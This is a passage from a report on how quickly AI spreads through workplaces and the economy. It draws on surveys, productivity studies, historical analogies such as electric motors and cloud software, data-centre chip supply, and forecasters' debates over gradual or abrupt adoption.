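The time window matters just as much. Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) reports that among the workers who used AI in the Census household survey, 24% had used it every day of the previous week and another 46% on at least one day. The other 30% had not used it that week. Applied to the 55% who used AI on the job, these shares imply that about 38% of workers used it weekly and 13% daily. Bick, Blandin and Deming's weekly figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 39.2%, according to the FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and Gallup's daily figure was 13%. The surveys nearly agree when they measure use over the same period. However,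 in another Gallup study, reported in Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026), only 28% of employees used AI at least weekly.

AI companies have a different source, their own chat logs. In the Anthropic Economic Index, for instance, Appel and colleagues classify conversations with Claude by the work task they seem to serve. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares such data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with workers' own answers. The correlation between any two of the four sources was no higher than 0.4. In OpenAI's data, more than 15% of chats are classified as editing written materials, yet only 2.4% of workers have an occupation whose official task list includes that task. A lawyer who polishes a contract is drafting a legal document, but the classifier has only the text and labels it as editing. Chat logs are therefore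 better for measuring what people type than for identifying which occupations AI is changing.

### From a licence to a changed job

A firm can pay for AI that nobody uses, and its staff can use AI without changing how they work. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes an index that Ramp, a corporate card issuer, bases on its customers' spending on AI companies' services. More than half of those customers paid for such services in September 2026. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and the index omits free tools and doesn't measure how much the paid ones are used.

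Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid version that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, shows how large the gap can be between the number of people who could run an AI tool and the number licensed to use it. In January 2026 Microsoft said it had sold 15 million licences. Microsoft 365 had about 450 million paying business users, almost all of whom could have run Copilot the same day, so only about 3% had a licence.

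Not everyone with a Copilot licence uses it. Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to 1,000 staff for three months in late 2024. About two-thirds used it at least once a week and 30% at least once a day. If Microsoft's licensed customers used it as often, about 2% of its business users would have used Copilot at least weekly in January 2026 and 1% at least daily. The department's evaluators found no firm evidence that the time staff saved had made the department more productive.

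Coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision, have changed work more. A programmer who uses one describes a change and later reviews the result instead of typing the code. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) suggests that a similar shift has begun in other jobs. In a survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said AI now does at least one task that they used to give to a colleague or contractor.

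Few firms have gone far in changing how they operate. In Bonney and colleagues' data, 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. About 8% of all firms use it in four or more. Of the firms that use AI, 66% said it only helped staff with their tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about how work is changing at 58 companies that use Claude. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Anthropic interviewed only its own customers, so these companies are probably further along in adopting AI than most.

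### What AI did to output

The clearest gains come from single tasks whose output is easy to count. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,200 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Some agents got it months before others, so the economists could compare those who had it with those who did not yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved by about 30%, and the most experienced hardly improved.

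A larger experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot covered 7,137 office workers at 66 firms and gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the workers. About 80% of that half used it. In the second half of the six-month trial, users spent about two hours less on email each week. The researchers found no change in how many tasks people did or which ones. Workers could answer email faster on their own, but meetings and the division of work depended on colleagues, half of whom did not have the tool.

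In early 2025 the research group METR timed 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks and found that AI made them 19% slower. When it repeated the experiment with tools from late 2025, developers returning from the first study were about 18% faster with AI, although the margin of error included no gain. The second estimate is probably too low, because some developers refused to do tasks without AI and withheld the tasks best suited to AI.

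Faster coding does not necessarily produce more finished software. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for reviews, attend meetings and coordinate with colleagues. In 2025, Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found in data on more than 10,000 developers that teams using AI heavily merged almost twice as many code changes, but the average review took 91% longer.

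*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Workers' own estimates also imply modest effects. In August 2026, workers reported that generative AI saved 2.1% of all working hours. Since 40.5% of workers used it, the average user saved about 5% of their hours, or two hours in a 40-hour week. That fits the Census Bureau's household survey, in which about a third of recent users said they finished tasks one to two hours faster (Stepler, 2026, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*). If workers had used all the saved time to do more of the same work,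 output per paid hour would be about 2% higher than without AI. The share of hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, so these time savings added at most about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

Some firms have hired less after adopting AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 with their own earlier employment trends. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further behind trend than at firms without AI. The whole gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay off more people. The study did not measure output, so it does not show whether these firms produced as much with fewer people. Few American firms have reported any effect on jobs, with 2.3% saying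 AI had increased their staff and 2.0% saying it had reduced it, according to Tabarrok.

### Forty years of electric motors

Economists who expect a long delay usually cite electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why computers had done so little for productivity and compared them with the electric motor.

Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1919. It rose from 10% to 50% in roughly 15 years.

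A factory in the 1880s had one large steam engine, which turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling. Leather belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Heavy machines had to stand near the engine, buildings had several floors to keep the shafts short, and a broken belt could stop a whole department. The first factories to buy electric motors usually put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. These factories saved some coal but otherwise worked as before.

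The larger gains came when manufacturers put a separate motor on each machine. They could then arrange machines in the order the product moved through the factory, build on one floor with better light, and switch off one machine without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings, which architects and engineers had to learn to design, and owners of old factories that still made money had little reason to abandon them. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of these motors.

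Replacing a factory's steam engine with one electric motor was a retrofit, like a software update, and achieved little on its own. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every form, meeting and approval is at the same stage. The comparison holds less well for timing, because a firm can redesign an approval process without demolishing a building.

### Cloud computing and business software

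Software can also spread slowly when it needs no new buildings. Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet in 2006. Eurostat found that 19% of EU firms with ten or more employees bought cloud services in 2014 and 45% in 2023, an increase of about three percentage points a year. Renting a server takes minutes, but moving an old program to it can require rewriting the program, finding out which other programs rely on it and showing an auditor that customers' data are safe.

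Business-management software takes even longer to replace, because one system runs a company's accounts, orders, stock and payroll. The German company SAP released a new generation of this software, S/4HANA, in 2015 and originally planned to stop supporting the old one in 2025, but later postponed the deadline to 2027. By the end of 2024, according to the research firm Gartner, only 39% of about 35,000 customers had bought licences for the new version, and customers buy the licence before they migrate.

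In 2018 the German supermarket chain Lidl abandoned its move to SAP software after seven years and a reported €500 million. Lidl valued its stock at the price it had paid, while SAP's standard software used the retail price. Lidl changed the software instead of its own method, and each change made the system slower and more expensive to maintain.

### Why measured productivity can fall first

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why a useful technology can at first seem to make firms less productive. Firms must retrain staff, clean up data and redesign processes, which takes time from people who would otherwise make products. Statisticians count those hours as work but do not count most of the results as output.

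Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a year. It assigns 10 of them to redesigning its processes for two years, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although all 100 people are still working and the redesign has value. In the third year all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, which overstates the improvement because the earlier figures did not include the investment that produced it. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly like a J. The firm recovers the 20 lost units after 16 months of higher output, more than three years after the redesign began.

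The three economists applied this correction to earlier spending on computers and software, and found that American productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed. McElheran and colleagues (2025) looked for the J-curve in American factories, using Census data from 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI lost productivity at first, with the largest losses at older firms. Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster, but this may partly reflect which firms survived.

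The J-curve can also become an excuse, because a dip looks the same in the first two years whether the firm is building something valuable or wasting money. The theory predicts that the gain arrives eventually and is largest in firms that reorganised most, and only the second prediction can be tested early. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI in more functions performed better commercially, but successful firms may have more money to spend on AI.

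### Faster than the PC, or as slow as ever

AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did, at least by the most generous measures. Harvard's tracker shows generative AI reaching about 44% of workers in a third of the time the personal computer took. Appel and colleagues estimate that AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five. Eurostat's figure for the share of firms using AI rose by 6.5 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, about twice the yearly increase for cloud computing.

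These comparisons count first use, which is unusually easy for AI because people already have the devices they need. An office that bought PCs in 1985 had committed more to the technology than someone who uses a chatbot once a month for a minor task.

Measures of deeper use look more like the older pattern. Bick and colleagues call current use "widespread but shallow" because workers in many occupations use generative AI, but in most occupations and tasks fewer than half do. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, executives who used AI did so for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

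Forecasts of how long deep use will take depend on the assumed growth curve. The share of working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. It would reach a quarter of all hours in about 2041 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points a year, or around the end of 2031 if it kept rising by the same percentage. In August 2026 the share was lower, at 5.3%, and the share of workers using generative AI had fallen to 40.5%, from 45.2% in May (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). Summer holidays or an unusual sample may explain part of the drop. A single survey wave is not enough to establish a decline, but it does not support the faster projection.

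### Whether agents can shorten the delay

AI agents can do some of the work of installing AI, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. Agents can read old code, connect programs, convert records and write tests to check that nothing has broken. If this work causes most of the delay in firms, the historical examples overstate how long adoption will take.

Some large companies have already shortened the technical part of a migration. Google's engineers reported in 2025 that a language model wrote about three-quarters of the code changes in 39 migrations over twelve months. They estimated that the work took half as long as it would have by hand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2024 that the time needed to upgrade a program to a newer version of Java had fallen from about 50 working days to a few hours. Both companies have well-tested code and thousands of programmers,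 unlike a hospital with a 25-year-old billing system.

The effect on a whole project depends on how much of it agents can do. If they can do a fraction f of the work, and do that part k times as fast, the project takes

new time ÷ old time = (1 − f) + f/k

A two-year project would take a little over 16 months if agents did 40% of the work five times as fast. Even if agents did that 40% instantly, the project would take more than 14 months, because managers would still have to agree on the new process, retrain people and satisfy auditors. If agents could do 80% of the work five times as fast, it would take less than nine months.

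The evidence from 2026 suggests that f is still well below 80% in most firms. Appel and colleagues found in 2025 that firms may need to modernise their data before AI can handle complex work, because the model needs information that is scattered across departments or known only to staff. An agent can search files for this information, but it cannot find what staff have not written down. Bick and colleagues found that clerical workers use generative AI less than predicted from their tasks, possibly because of rules on compliance and data privacy. In February 2026, OpenAI recruited consulting firms, including McKinsey and Accenture, to help companies install its agents, which suggests that it did not expect the agents to manage the installation alone.

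AI use has grown faster in the Census Bureau's figures since March 2026. This could be an early sign that agents are making AI easier to adopt, but better models, lower prices or firms following their competitors could also explain it. A clearer sign would be a rise in the share of firms that use AI in four or more functions, since those firms have to connect it to more of their systems. That share was about 8% in the winter survey.

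## Data-centre chips: the installed base behind AI services

An AI agent takes up part of a data-centre chip for every hour it works. Companies have to buy, house and power these chips, so a shortage can hold back a service even when every connected device could use it.

### How many chips there are

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic that AI models need. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Most chip designers do not publish exact sales, so the research group Epoch AI estimates them from company accounts, analysts' price estimates and press reports.

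Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts all chips into H100-equivalents, because a new chip does several times as much work as an old one. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

By the end of 2025 chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of them were running if companies took three months to install a chip, or about 12 million if they took six.

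Growth slowed a little in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring the stock to about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold. That measure also counts memory and the connections between chips, which agents depend on because they work through long documents and histories.

### Why a fast-growing base is a young one

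If a stock grows by a share g in a year and owners retire nothing, last year's units make up 1/(1 + g) of the total. The rest are new:

share installed in the past year = 1 − 1/(1 + g)

In a stock that doubles each year (g = 1), half the units are new. If owners also retire a share d of last year's units, the share of new units becomes 1 − (1 − d)/(1 + g). The table uses an illustrative retirement rate of 10% a year for AI chips.

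| | Growth per year | New share without retirements | New share with retirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cars, 2024 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| A stock that doubles each year | 100% | 50% | 55% |
| AI chips, 2026 | 160% | 62% | 65% |

Scrappage does most of the work of renewing the car fleet, but it hardly affects AI chips.

If every chip sold from a certain date had a new feature, the feature's share of the stock would rise from 10% to 50% in a little over seven months at the growth rate of 2026. That counts as abrupt under the one-year threshold, as it would for any stock growing by more than 80% a year. Real chip generations take longer to spread, because companies phase them in and rivals sell other designs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 200,000 of its first Blackwell chips in the last quarter of 2024. A year later, Blackwell chips provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing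 capacity.

The installed base stays this young only while purchases keep growing. If companies bought the same amount of capacity every year, the share bought in the past year would fall from 62% to 38% after one year and 28% after two. If chips lasted six years, it would eventually settle at 17%, still three times the figure for cars.

Purchases may well stop growing so fast. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) names short reinvestment cycles and uncertain demand as risks over the next few years. Companies that must soon replace their chips need the old ones to earn back their cost first.

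### How long chips stay in service

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. In their accounts for 2025, Microsoft and Alphabet used six years for servers, and Meta used five and a half. Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. The investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years would be more realistic for AI chips. The choice greatly affects reported profits, since a $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year to expenses if depreciated over six years and $10,000 a year if depreciated over three.

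These are accounting periods, and a chip can work for more or less time than its owner assumed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that, for leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Chips too slow to train the largest models can still run finished ones, and many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

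Although high demand gives owners a reason to keep old chips, they may still want to replace them when electricity is limited. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020. A data centre that cannot get more power could roughly triple its computing output by replacing A100s with B200s.

The dispute over service life matters more for profits than for the size of the installed base. Total capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, so chips sold before 2024 account for only about 4% of the capacity sold by the end of 2026. If owners scrapped all of those chips at once, growth would replace the lost capacity in about two weeks.

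### Getting more from the same chips

Like the computers in older Teslas, data-centre chips are limited by having to fetch a model's weights from memory to produce each token. In a data centre, though, each fetch can serve many users at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, with a trillion weights. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 Blackwell chips can read them all in just under a thousandth of a second.

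One reading is enough to produce the next token for everyone the rack is serving. In theory, a rack serving 100 people at once produces about 109,000 tokens a second, and one serving 870 produces about 667,000. Beyond that point the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so adding people only slows the service for each of them. After comparing its theory with real tests, Epoch AI puts the practical figure at about 400,000 tokens a second.

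Providers can raise output further by changing the software. A chip is short of arithmetic capacity while it processes a request and short of memory bandwidth while it writes the answer, so overlapping the two jobs for different users wastes less of both. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction means the chip reads the large model's weights one time fewer. The rack then writes answers about three times as fast, and its total output rises 1.6 to 2 times.

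The largest savings come from smaller or better-trained models. Kimi K2.6 scored about as well on Epoch AI's capabilities index as GPT-5 had in August 2025, at less than a seventh of GPT-5.5's price. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that fall.

### One server, six years of upgrades

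To separate the effects of software and hardware, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, trained the same image-recognition model many times on a small server. Between December 2025 and November 2026 they measured the server's electricity use with different Nvidia graphics cards and with versions of PyTorch, the most common software for building AI models, from late 2020 to mid-2026. They then used these tests to model one server from January 2021 to December 2026, rather than running it for six years.

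On one card, PyTorch updates roughly doubled the number of images processed per unit of electricity by early 2024, and then the gains stopped. Users had to switch on the new features to benefit. With the three main features on, the server was about four times as efficient as with all of them off.

New cards improved efficiency about as much as new software did. The two newest generations in the test were about twice as efficient as the one before, which was about five times as efficient as its predecessor. Part of this gain came from software, because the older cards ran some of the new features slowly or not at all. Multiplying the software gain by the hardware gain would therefore count some of the improvement twice.

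The next table compares each choice's total greenhouse gas emissions in Germany, including those from making the equipment, with those from keeping a 2019 card for all six years and updating its software. The workload is constant and initially keeps the 2019 card busy 90% of the time.

| Choice | Emissions over six years |
|---|---|
| Keep the card and never update the software | +35% |
| Buy a new card in 2021 | −13% |
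| Buy new cards in 2021 and 2024 | −10% |
| Buy new cards and a new server each time | +51% |

For a server that started out busy only 30% of the time, buying one new card did not reduce emissions, and buying two raised them by 10%. Software updates also postponed the need for new hardware. If such a server's workload doubled every three years, it would need about 120% of the old card's original capacity by the end of 2026, which the same card could supply with updated software.

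These numbers come from training one image model on one machine, so they don't apply directly to chatbots. Large providers also have engineers who adopt new software quickly, while a university laboratory may leave a fourfold gain unused for years.

### The shortage of 2026

Better software has not been enough to meet demand. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that providers processed was growing about tenfold. The comparison is rough, because the token counts mix large models with small ones that need far less computing. But the hourly price of renting a GPU had also risen about 30% since the start of the year.

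Providers responded by rationing use. Anthropic reduced its users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times, much as Apple later put daily limits on Siri AI. Companies can also restrict the models that need the most computing power to people who pay more, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In the reach formula, rationing lowers the permitted share.

Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for extra capacity, renting all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is more than it spent on computing in all of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, its spending on computing and infrastructure had reached nearly $10 billion and was growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

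Several bottlenecks limit supply, and relieving one of them does little if another remains:

- **Chips.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and on fast memory from three suppliers. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of that memory and of the capacity for packaging it with processors in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Memory was perhaps the tightest limit at the end of that year.
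- **Power.** A chip draws about 1,000 watts, and the whole data centre needs roughly twice that for each chip. A million new chips therefore need about 2 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so if capacity grows 2.6-fold, electricity demand still almost doubles.
- **Construction.** CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that it had cut installation from about three months to a few weeks. But it can install chips that quickly only in a finished building with a grid connection, which usually takes years to get.

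### How many people could have an agent

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how many people could use an agent for four hours a day. The estimate starts from the output of all Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 if they ran Kimi K2.6 on requests averaging 25,000 input tokens, a typical length for coding agents.

| Step | Assumption | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | 6 billion |
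| All AI chips, end of 2025 | Blackwell was 40% of capacity, and other chips work equally well | 15 billion |
| All AI chips, end of 2026 | Capacity grew 2.6-fold | 39 billion |
| Chips in operation | 80%, with a three-month delay | 31 billion |
| Chips available for agents | Half, since the rest train models, rank adverts and do other work | 16 billion |

If each agent writes 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed users find acceptable, these chips could run about 450 million agents at once. If people use an agent for four hours a day, on average a sixth of them are online at any time. If a third are online at the busiest hour, the chips could serve about 1.3 billion people.

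That number depends heavily on the model and on how much text it has to process. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was priced at 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6, but Epoch AI guesses that about half of its price was profit, so it probably costs nearly four times as much to run. Longer inputs reduce output much more, because the chips have to process and store all that text.

| Model | 25,000 tokens of input | 128,000 tokens of input |
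|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.3 billion people | 110 million people |
| A model as costly as GPT-5.5 | 360 million people | 30 million people |

The right-hand column is probably too low. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but a provider can store and reuse its work on earlier steps of a task. On the other hand, the estimate assumes only about 500,000 tokens per person per day. Epoch AI calculates that Meta employees used about twice that on average, and some Apple engineers reportedly had a budget for about ten times as much.

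Today's chips could give nearly all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users an agent based on a model like Kimi K2.6 for short tasks, provided nobody else used the chips. For long tasks with a model as compute-intensive as GPT-5.5, the same chips could serve about one in 40 of those users.

When chips are the only limit, a capability needs five times the computing capacity to go from 10% to 50% of users. That takes about 1.7 years if capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, as general capacity does, and just over one year at the 4.6-fold annual growth of capacity for agents. This is fast, but much slower than a server-side update. More efficient software could shorten it to under a year. The chip shortage mainly limits access to the newest models, because the cost of matching last year's best falls so quickly.

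### China's smaller share

Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Per person, the United States has received about 30 times as much as China. For most countries the imbalance matters less than it would for cars, because someone in Brazil can use a chatbot that runs in Virginia. China depends more on its own data centres because OpenAI and some other American companies do not offer their services there.

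The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then partly loosened them later that year. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produced about 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). The 2025 figure was about 4% of the capacity the world added that year. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

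China's total is uncertain because some of its chips were smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered this way by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's capacity, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. A New York Times article, quoted in *Weekly* from the newsletter chipbriefing, put Chinese companies' holdings at 1.16 million, though the two figures may cover different chips. Epoch AI notes that American rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, so neither figure includes all the capacity they can use.

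If China has a tenth of the world's chips and uses them as the estimate above assumes, it could give between 3 million and 130 million of its 1.4 billion people an agent for four hours a day. Its developers therefore have a strong reason to build models that need less computing.

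## Gradual or abrupt: what forecasters conclude

Even with enough chips to run millions of AI workers, companies would still have to put those workers to use. Forecasters who agree about how fast AI models will improve can disagree by decades about how long that will take. Some expect the speed to depend on people and organisations, as it did with earlier technologies. Others expect AI to become good enough to do much of the adoption work itself.

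### People and organisations set the pace

The best-known case for slow spread is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades. They distinguish four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use those products, and organisations and laws change around them. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so speeding up the early stages does little to shorten the later ones.

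Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest evidence that people can have a capability without using it comes from ChatGPT. Almost a year after OpenAI offered users models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. They reported this later in 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and concluded that instant release has probably made AI spread only slightly faster.

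That example also supports the case for abrupt change. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that use of reasoning models rose sharply once GPT-5's router chose them for users. Some of what looks like slowness in users comes from a confusing menu, which a company can fix in a day.

Other habits change more slowly. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

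Slow adoption may also slow progress in the models themselves. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, each round of progress would then have to wait until companies had widely deployed the previous one. The article also gives the counter-argument that an AI superhuman at programming might have picked up general skills, such as planning, and so need much less practice in other fields.

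The strongest objections come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI soon automates its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would keep spreading slowly in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. The group's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, as a counterexample. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

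Narayanan and Kapoor's category of high-consequence tasks is meant to exclude answering questions on a social network, but their distinction is hard to apply. A patient can ask a chatbot about chest pain without anyone's approval, though the risk is serious, while a doctor who asks the same question at work has to follow rules on liability and professional conduct. The need for approval seems to slow AI's spread more than high stakes do.

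The slow-diffusion position has since become more open to change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They also look at how each bottleneck might be eased. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years, so they ask whether computer simulations could speed up drug testing and how regulators could work differently.

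If governments can remove bottlenecks, forecasters cannot treat the permitted share as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. AI may therefore spread sooner in work such as programming, where a test can show whether the result is right.

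### AI that helps to install itself

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that AI with human-like abilities would spread extremely fast, partly because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. He adds that hiring people is risky because employers find it hard to tell good applicants from bad ones, but a company that trusted one AI worker could run as many copies as it liked. Patel also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects human-level AI to be able to join an economy immediately, as skilled immigrants do.

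Patel concludes that existing AI must lack important abilities, because it is spreading slowly and human-like AI would spread quickly. He calls the usual explanation, that technology takes time to spread, "cope". He thinks the most important missing ability is learning on the job, as a new employee does, and that AI may need another 5 to 10 years to match people at it. He expects human-like AI to be adopted very quickly once it exists.

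Slow uptake could have other causes, though. In the year after Patel wrote this, models improved greatly, while the share of American businesses using AI rose from about 17% to 25%. Patel could attribute the slow rise to what the models still cannot learn, and Narayanan and Kapoor to organisations. The adoption figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

The comparison with immigrants also has limits. A surgeon who moves to another country usually has to requalify before operating, despite having the skill, and an AI surgeon would need permission too. An immigrant takes one job at a time, usually one that already exists, whereas a firm that runs a thousand copies of an AI worker has to pay for the chips and decide who checks the copies' work and who is responsible for their mistakes.

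The AI Futures Project predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will start improving itself in a loop, leading to models that go beyond human-like workers and are so capable that today's arguments about what AI cannot do will no longer apply. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, a member of the group, puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

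Even forecasters who expect human-level AI soon can consider mass replacement of workers by 2030 unlikely, because AI may be able to do a job before it replaces the person who does it. A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, combined his odds for capability with his odds for the delay before adoption, and got a 1-in-16 chance that AI would replace half of knowledge-work positions by 2030.

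Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better-designed AI cannot remove external limits such as laws, experiments and other people's decisions. But they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Self-improvement is therefore the development most likely to bring the two sides closer to agreement.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to progress rapidly and have rapid effects. According to Sarma and colleagues, he wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and in January 2026 he predicted that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. He expects AI that is good at coding and research to help build the next generation of AI.

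Kapoor and colleagues say that AI chief executives who predict a century of progress in a few years often ignore bottlenecks. This is not quite fair to Amodei. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, but he also discusses slow experiments, scarce data and human institutions. He expects these to hold AI back at first, but thinks AI will find ways round many of them later.

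A takeoff described as "slow" can still be very fast. Sarma and colleagues cite a definition by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. They also describe a case in which AI improves rapidly inside laboratories while its use elsewhere grows slowly. Outsiders would then know little about what the models could do until companies released them.

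### A small forecast for cars

The reach formula from the start of the report makes these arguments easier to test. Suppose a company develops a new AI capability for cars, and American owners keep replacing 5.5% of the fleet each year. The capability could reach cars in three ways.

A new car feature may need new hardware, such as a better sensor. If every new car has that hardware from the first day and owners scrap only cars without it, 27.5% of cars have it after five years. If owners scrap cars at random, the figure is 24%. Automatic emergency braking spread much more slowly because carmakers took years to make it standard.

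The capability may instead run on hardware that 30% of cars already have. If 90% of those cars get the update, 27% of the fleet has the capability within a few months, almost as much as replacement alone achieves in five years. After that, its share grows only as owners buy new cars, no faster than it would have grown from 27% without the update. It reaches 50% after a little over four years if owners scrap only cars without the capability, and after almost seven if they scrap cars at random.

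Some capabilities, such as a voice assistant that diagnoses faults, could run on servers. Steering has to run in the car, because a car cannot stop steering when it loses its connection. The table assumes that drivers can reach the voice assistant through their phones in 90% of cars.

| How the capability arrives | Cars that could use it after 3 months | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
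| New hardware | 1% | 28% | 55% |
| Update, with 30% of cars ready | 28% | 55% | 82% |
| Servers, through the driver's phone | 90% | 90% | 90% |

These figures are upper limits because they count every car that could use the capability, whether or not anyone uses it. If drivers adopted the voice assistant as quickly as phone owners have adopted ChatGPT, its use would still take over four years to rise from 10% to 50%.

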